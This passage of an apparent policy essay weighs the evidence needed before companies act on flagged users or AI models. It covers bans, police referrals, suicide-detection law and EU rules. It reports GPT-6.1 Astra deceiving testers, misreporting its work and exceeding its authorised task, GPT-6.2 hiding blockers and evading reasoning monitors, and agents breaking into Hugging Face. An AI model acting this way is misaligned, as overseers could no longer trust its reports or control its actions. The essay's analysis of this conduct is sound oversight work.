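| Thresholds, and whether researchers set them in advance | Unmet | Met: 90% and 50% |
| Whether assessors knew the test result or the truth | Unmet: OpenAI describes reviewers reading conversations because a system flagged them | Met: the blue team didn't know which models were which |
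| Treatment between the test and the outcome | Unmet: a ban or police visit can change the outcome | Met: the team retrained copies |
| Results tabulated against the truth | Unmet | Met |
| Error rates with confidence intervals | Unmet | Unmet: too few models |

The sandbagging game does well on this list even though the blue team did badly. STARD is a standard for reporting, so a study can follow it and still show that a test is poor. OpenAI's violence classifier may be much better than the blue team's methods, but outsiders have no study to judge it by.

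### Actions on users

The next table lists a company's possible actions, roughly in order of severity and permanence. The last column applies the rule that an action needs stronger evidence if taking it by mistake would be worse.

| Action | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious replies | Less useful answers for a while | An automated flag with a known false alarm rate on ordinary conversations |
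| Crisis resources | Annoyance, sometimes shame | Words that a clinician would take as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts |
| Ended chat or temporary suspension | Temporary loss of a tool, and perhaps of support | Explicit or repeated signs across the whole conversation, and a quick appeal |
| Ban | Lasting loss of the account | A breach of the rules that a person has confirmed |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Loss of privacy that nobody can restore | A trained reviewer's view that the danger is current, and no sign that the contact is part of it |
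| Referral to the police | Fear, arrest or injury | A reviewer's view of the full history, support beyond the words that set off the classifier, and a record of how earlier referrals turned out |

OpenAI already automates the mildest of these actions. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk, including on a broader range of subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses. A wrongly flagged security researcher would get worse answers. The mistake is easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices it, and a user who doesn't know about a flag can't appeal against it. Even mild, automatic actions therefore need regular checks on a random sample of the people affected.

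A ban, unlike a referral, can rest entirely on what the user has already done, such as asking for help with an attack. OpenAI describes most bans for violence as a matter between the company and the user. But a ban is weak protection for other people. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account, and a company that closes an account may lose its only way of seeing what the user does next.

Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI now notifies parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violent threats, and TecnoAndroid adds that this can include notice of a suspension. OpenAI says it shares only what parents need to keep a teenager safe. But any notice that mentions violence may put a teenager in a violent home at risk, so reviewers should look for signs of abuse before sending one.

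No company has published the record of past referrals that the last row requires. This gap is a reason to limit referrals to cases with strong support, such as a user naming a victim, a place and a date, and to start recording what the police find. If companies ignored such a user while waiting for good statistics, someone could die.

### Actions on AI systems

For an AI system, the least costly actions do no harm to anyone outside the company, so they need very little evidence.

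| Action | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun under changed conditions | Some computing time | Any odd result |
| Further testing, including by outsiders | Days or weeks of work | An odd result that survives a rerun |
| Retraining | Expense, and perhaps a model that hides the fault better | A repeatable fault, an unchanged copy for comparison, and new tests to use afterwards |
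| Pause in training or use | Idle staff and computers | A confirmed breach of controls, or a serious danger that tests can't rule out |
| Withheld release | Lost income, and customers left with an older model | Failure to meet a standard set in advance, or clearly worse conduct than the previous model |

A developer that retrains a model until a detector stops flagging it may have taught the model to avoid the detector. Keeping an unchanged copy of the original model lets evaluators compare it with the retrained one, using a method that played no part in the training.

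OpenAI has paused work on both of the grounds in the table. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Acting because a danger can't be ruled out is a very low standard of proof, but a reasonable one for a danger of this size.

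The other pause followed a confirmed breach. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). The company used the time to isolate its test environments better and monitor agents more closely. Both pauses were temporary, but a company can't take back a police visit in the same way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the internal tests. The model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,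 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "laziness". The two behaviours may be connected, since an agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past one that somebody put there on purpose. Jain said the balance was difficult to get right.

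The press accounts give no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model overstepped in one test run in ten or one in a thousand, or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. Calling the model "deceptive" also went further than the decision required. If a model reports work it hasn't done, customers can't rely on its reports, whether or not it intends to deceive them.

Withholding a model takes less certainty than accusing a person, and one reason is that it doesn't require judging intent. OpenAI could act on conduct alone, but when a company reports a user for planning an attack, the case depends entirely on what the user intends.

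A developer can also repeat a test as often as it likes, which no company can do with a user. Suppose the earlier model overstepped its permission in 2% of test runs and the new one in 4%. About 1,140 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A mistake about an AI system also does different harm from a mistake about a user. If OpenAI was wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost some income and its customers waited longer for a better tool. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it kept the underlying model for future versions and planned to look for the cause of the fault and reward correct behaviour in training. A person wrongly reported to the police may lose a job or spend weeks in custody. People also have a right to be presumed innocent, while a company has no comparable right to have its product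 presumed safe.

The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. But the new model has a related fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section on "blocker deception".

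GPT-6.2 may well be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, because OpenAI compared it with the older GPT-6. But OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 met it. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. As thezvi argues, this makes similar scores less reassuring than they were for the earlier model.

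Withholding a model from release does not prevent all of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a developer that uses a model only internally still needs the controls that a public release would require.

### California's law on suicidal users

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires one of the mildest actions on fairly weak evidence. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, and they must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation,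 whichever is greater.

In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson writes that she knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings. One candidate is to send people short surveys several times a day asking how they feel, but this depends on users answering them. Nearly a dozen states now have laws on suicide detection by companion chatbots, but none sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

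Hanson also describes a "critical gap" in pilot studies of language models. The models responded well to explicit statements of intent but inconsistently to passive ones. In one test, a user said they had been wondering about death lately but hadn't thought about how or when. The chatbot treated this as philosophy and gave no crisis resources.

Her argument about prediction is correct but only partly applies to the Californian text. The duty to show a crisis line depends on what a user expresses, which clinicians can judge from a conversation without forecasting anything. Her second argument is more damaging, because a passive remark about death can also express suicidal thoughts. The annual figure counts only flags, so it leaves out any such remarks that were missed, and a company that showed the crisis line to everybody would report the highest number.

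Better detection may also conflict with privacy law. Washington State restricts how companies use health data they infer about people, which includes a flag for suicide risk. Developers could train on clinical records, but removing the 18 identifiers listed in federal health privacy rules can also remove context the model needs. Keeping that context makes patients easier to identify. Hanson suggests human review for cases the models may miss, and clearer legal protection for companies that try to balance safety and privacy.

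### European and Canadian rules on predicted crime

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A company that scored users by age, nationality and mood, then reported the top scorers, would be close to what the legislators wanted to stop. A message in which someone describes buying a rifle to kill a named person is a different kind of evidence. The difficult cases lie between these. For example, a model might build a risk score from months of gloomy but lawful conversation, and an employee who approved the score wouldn't add any facts to support it.

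Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place". This looks like a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, since a likely crime may be months away. According to its recitals, the Act gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes.

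It isn't settled whether Article 18 applies to chatbots. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues that chatbots are hosting services because they store users' input at the users' request. Kaun also argues that they can't be "online platforms", a category with stricter duties, because they don't spread information to the public. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* offers some support for classing chatbots as hosting services, since it lists ChatGPT as a covered service and describes notices under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. But the letter also covers a developer forum and a catalogue of custom chatbots, which host content in a more ordinary sense.

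On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such decision about a chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU and the deadline for compliance in January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, but the search-engine label doesn't by itself determine whether Article 18 applies. Before the decision, Kaun warned that this label would cover only the part of a chatbot that searches the internet.

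Even if Article 18 applies, its duty begins only when the company becomes "aware". Kaun describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in May 2025, reportedly after using ChatGPT to discuss his approach and develop a manifesto. If no employee read those chats, a court would have to decide whether an automated flag could make the company "aware".

Canadian politicians are considering a duty to report threats. A federal privacy law, PIPEDA, already lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a life, but the company must then tell the person the information is about in writing without delay. A new duty would therefore change companies' incentives more than their powers. Its drafters would have to choose between basing the duty on what staff know and basing it on what they should have known. The first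 option would give companies an incentive not to look for threats, which is what worries Lior. The second would be close to an order to scan every conversation.

For AI systems, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law thus separates what a model does when researchers try to elicit misbehaviour from what it does otherwise, a distinction Summerfield and colleagues would recognise.

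### Reporting an image and reporting a plan

Supporters of a duty to report threats often point to the duty to report child abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of such material in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That was 69% more than the 75,027 reports it made in the first half of 2025.

According to its report for early 2025, OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image, and sends supplementary reports when it has more information about egregious cases. The totals therefore can't be used as a count of offenders, and the rise could reflect more users, more abuse, better detection or more reports per case.

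US law on reporting child abuse material distinguishes evidence of an apparent offence from evidence that one may be coming. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider must report an apparent offence once it has actual knowledge of the facts. If the facts indicate that an offence may be planned or imminent, the provider is allowed to report it but doesn't have to.

There are good reasons to treat child abuse images and threats differently. Possessing the image is usually a crime in itself, and a reviewer can look at it. Software can also match a known image by its digital fingerprint, or hash, with few mistakes. New images are harder to identify, and context still matters, as it did when parents photographed their child for a medical purpose. But a message about a planned shooting is at most evidence of something that hasn't happened. If a legislature applied the child abuse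 rule to threats, it would impose the same duty without the evidence that makes that duty workable.

A narrower rule would fit the comparison better. It would cover only threats that are crimes once sent and users' reports of having already stalked or attacked someone. A company would have to predict much less under this rule, although it would miss someone who is planning an attack but asks only about buildings and guns.

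### What OpenAI's safety report should contain

As Rijo notes, OpenAI has not listed the figures it will publish in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027. It has promised to share "meaningful findings", which leaves the company to decide what is meaningful. To judge the flags, outsiders would need at least the following:

- **Definitions.** What counts as a flag, a case and a referral, and on what date any criteria changed.
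- **Numbers at each stage.** How many accounts OpenAI screened, flagged, read, escalated, banned and referred, by quarter and country.
- **Accuracy checks.** The results when outside experts read a random mix of referred, dismissed and unflagged conversations without knowing which were which.
- **Outcomes.** What the police found after each referral, including "nothing" and "not known".
- **Misses.** How many people known to have committed serious violence had used ChatGPT, and at what stage the process dropped their accounts.
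- **Delay.** The time from the alarming message to the referral.
- **Mistakes.** Successful appeals, harm during police visits, and differences in false positive rates between languages and age groups.

OpenAI's figures on government requests for data are already a model for part of this. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI listed 224 requests for data other than the content of conversations. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, from 307 accounts. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data for one. Reporting requests, disclosures and accounts separately prevents the kind of confusion that surrounds the 200 referrals. Publishing error rates also has a precedent, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires the companies it covers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

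The "not known" outcomes matter as much as the others. Suppose OpenAI made 400 referrals in six months and the police told it what they found in 240 cases, 60 of which involved a real danger. Then 25% of the referrals with known outcomes were right, but the share for all 400 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 160 involved a real danger, to 55%, if all of them did. Readers could not calculate either limit from a report that gave only the 60 successes, or only the most dramatic of them.
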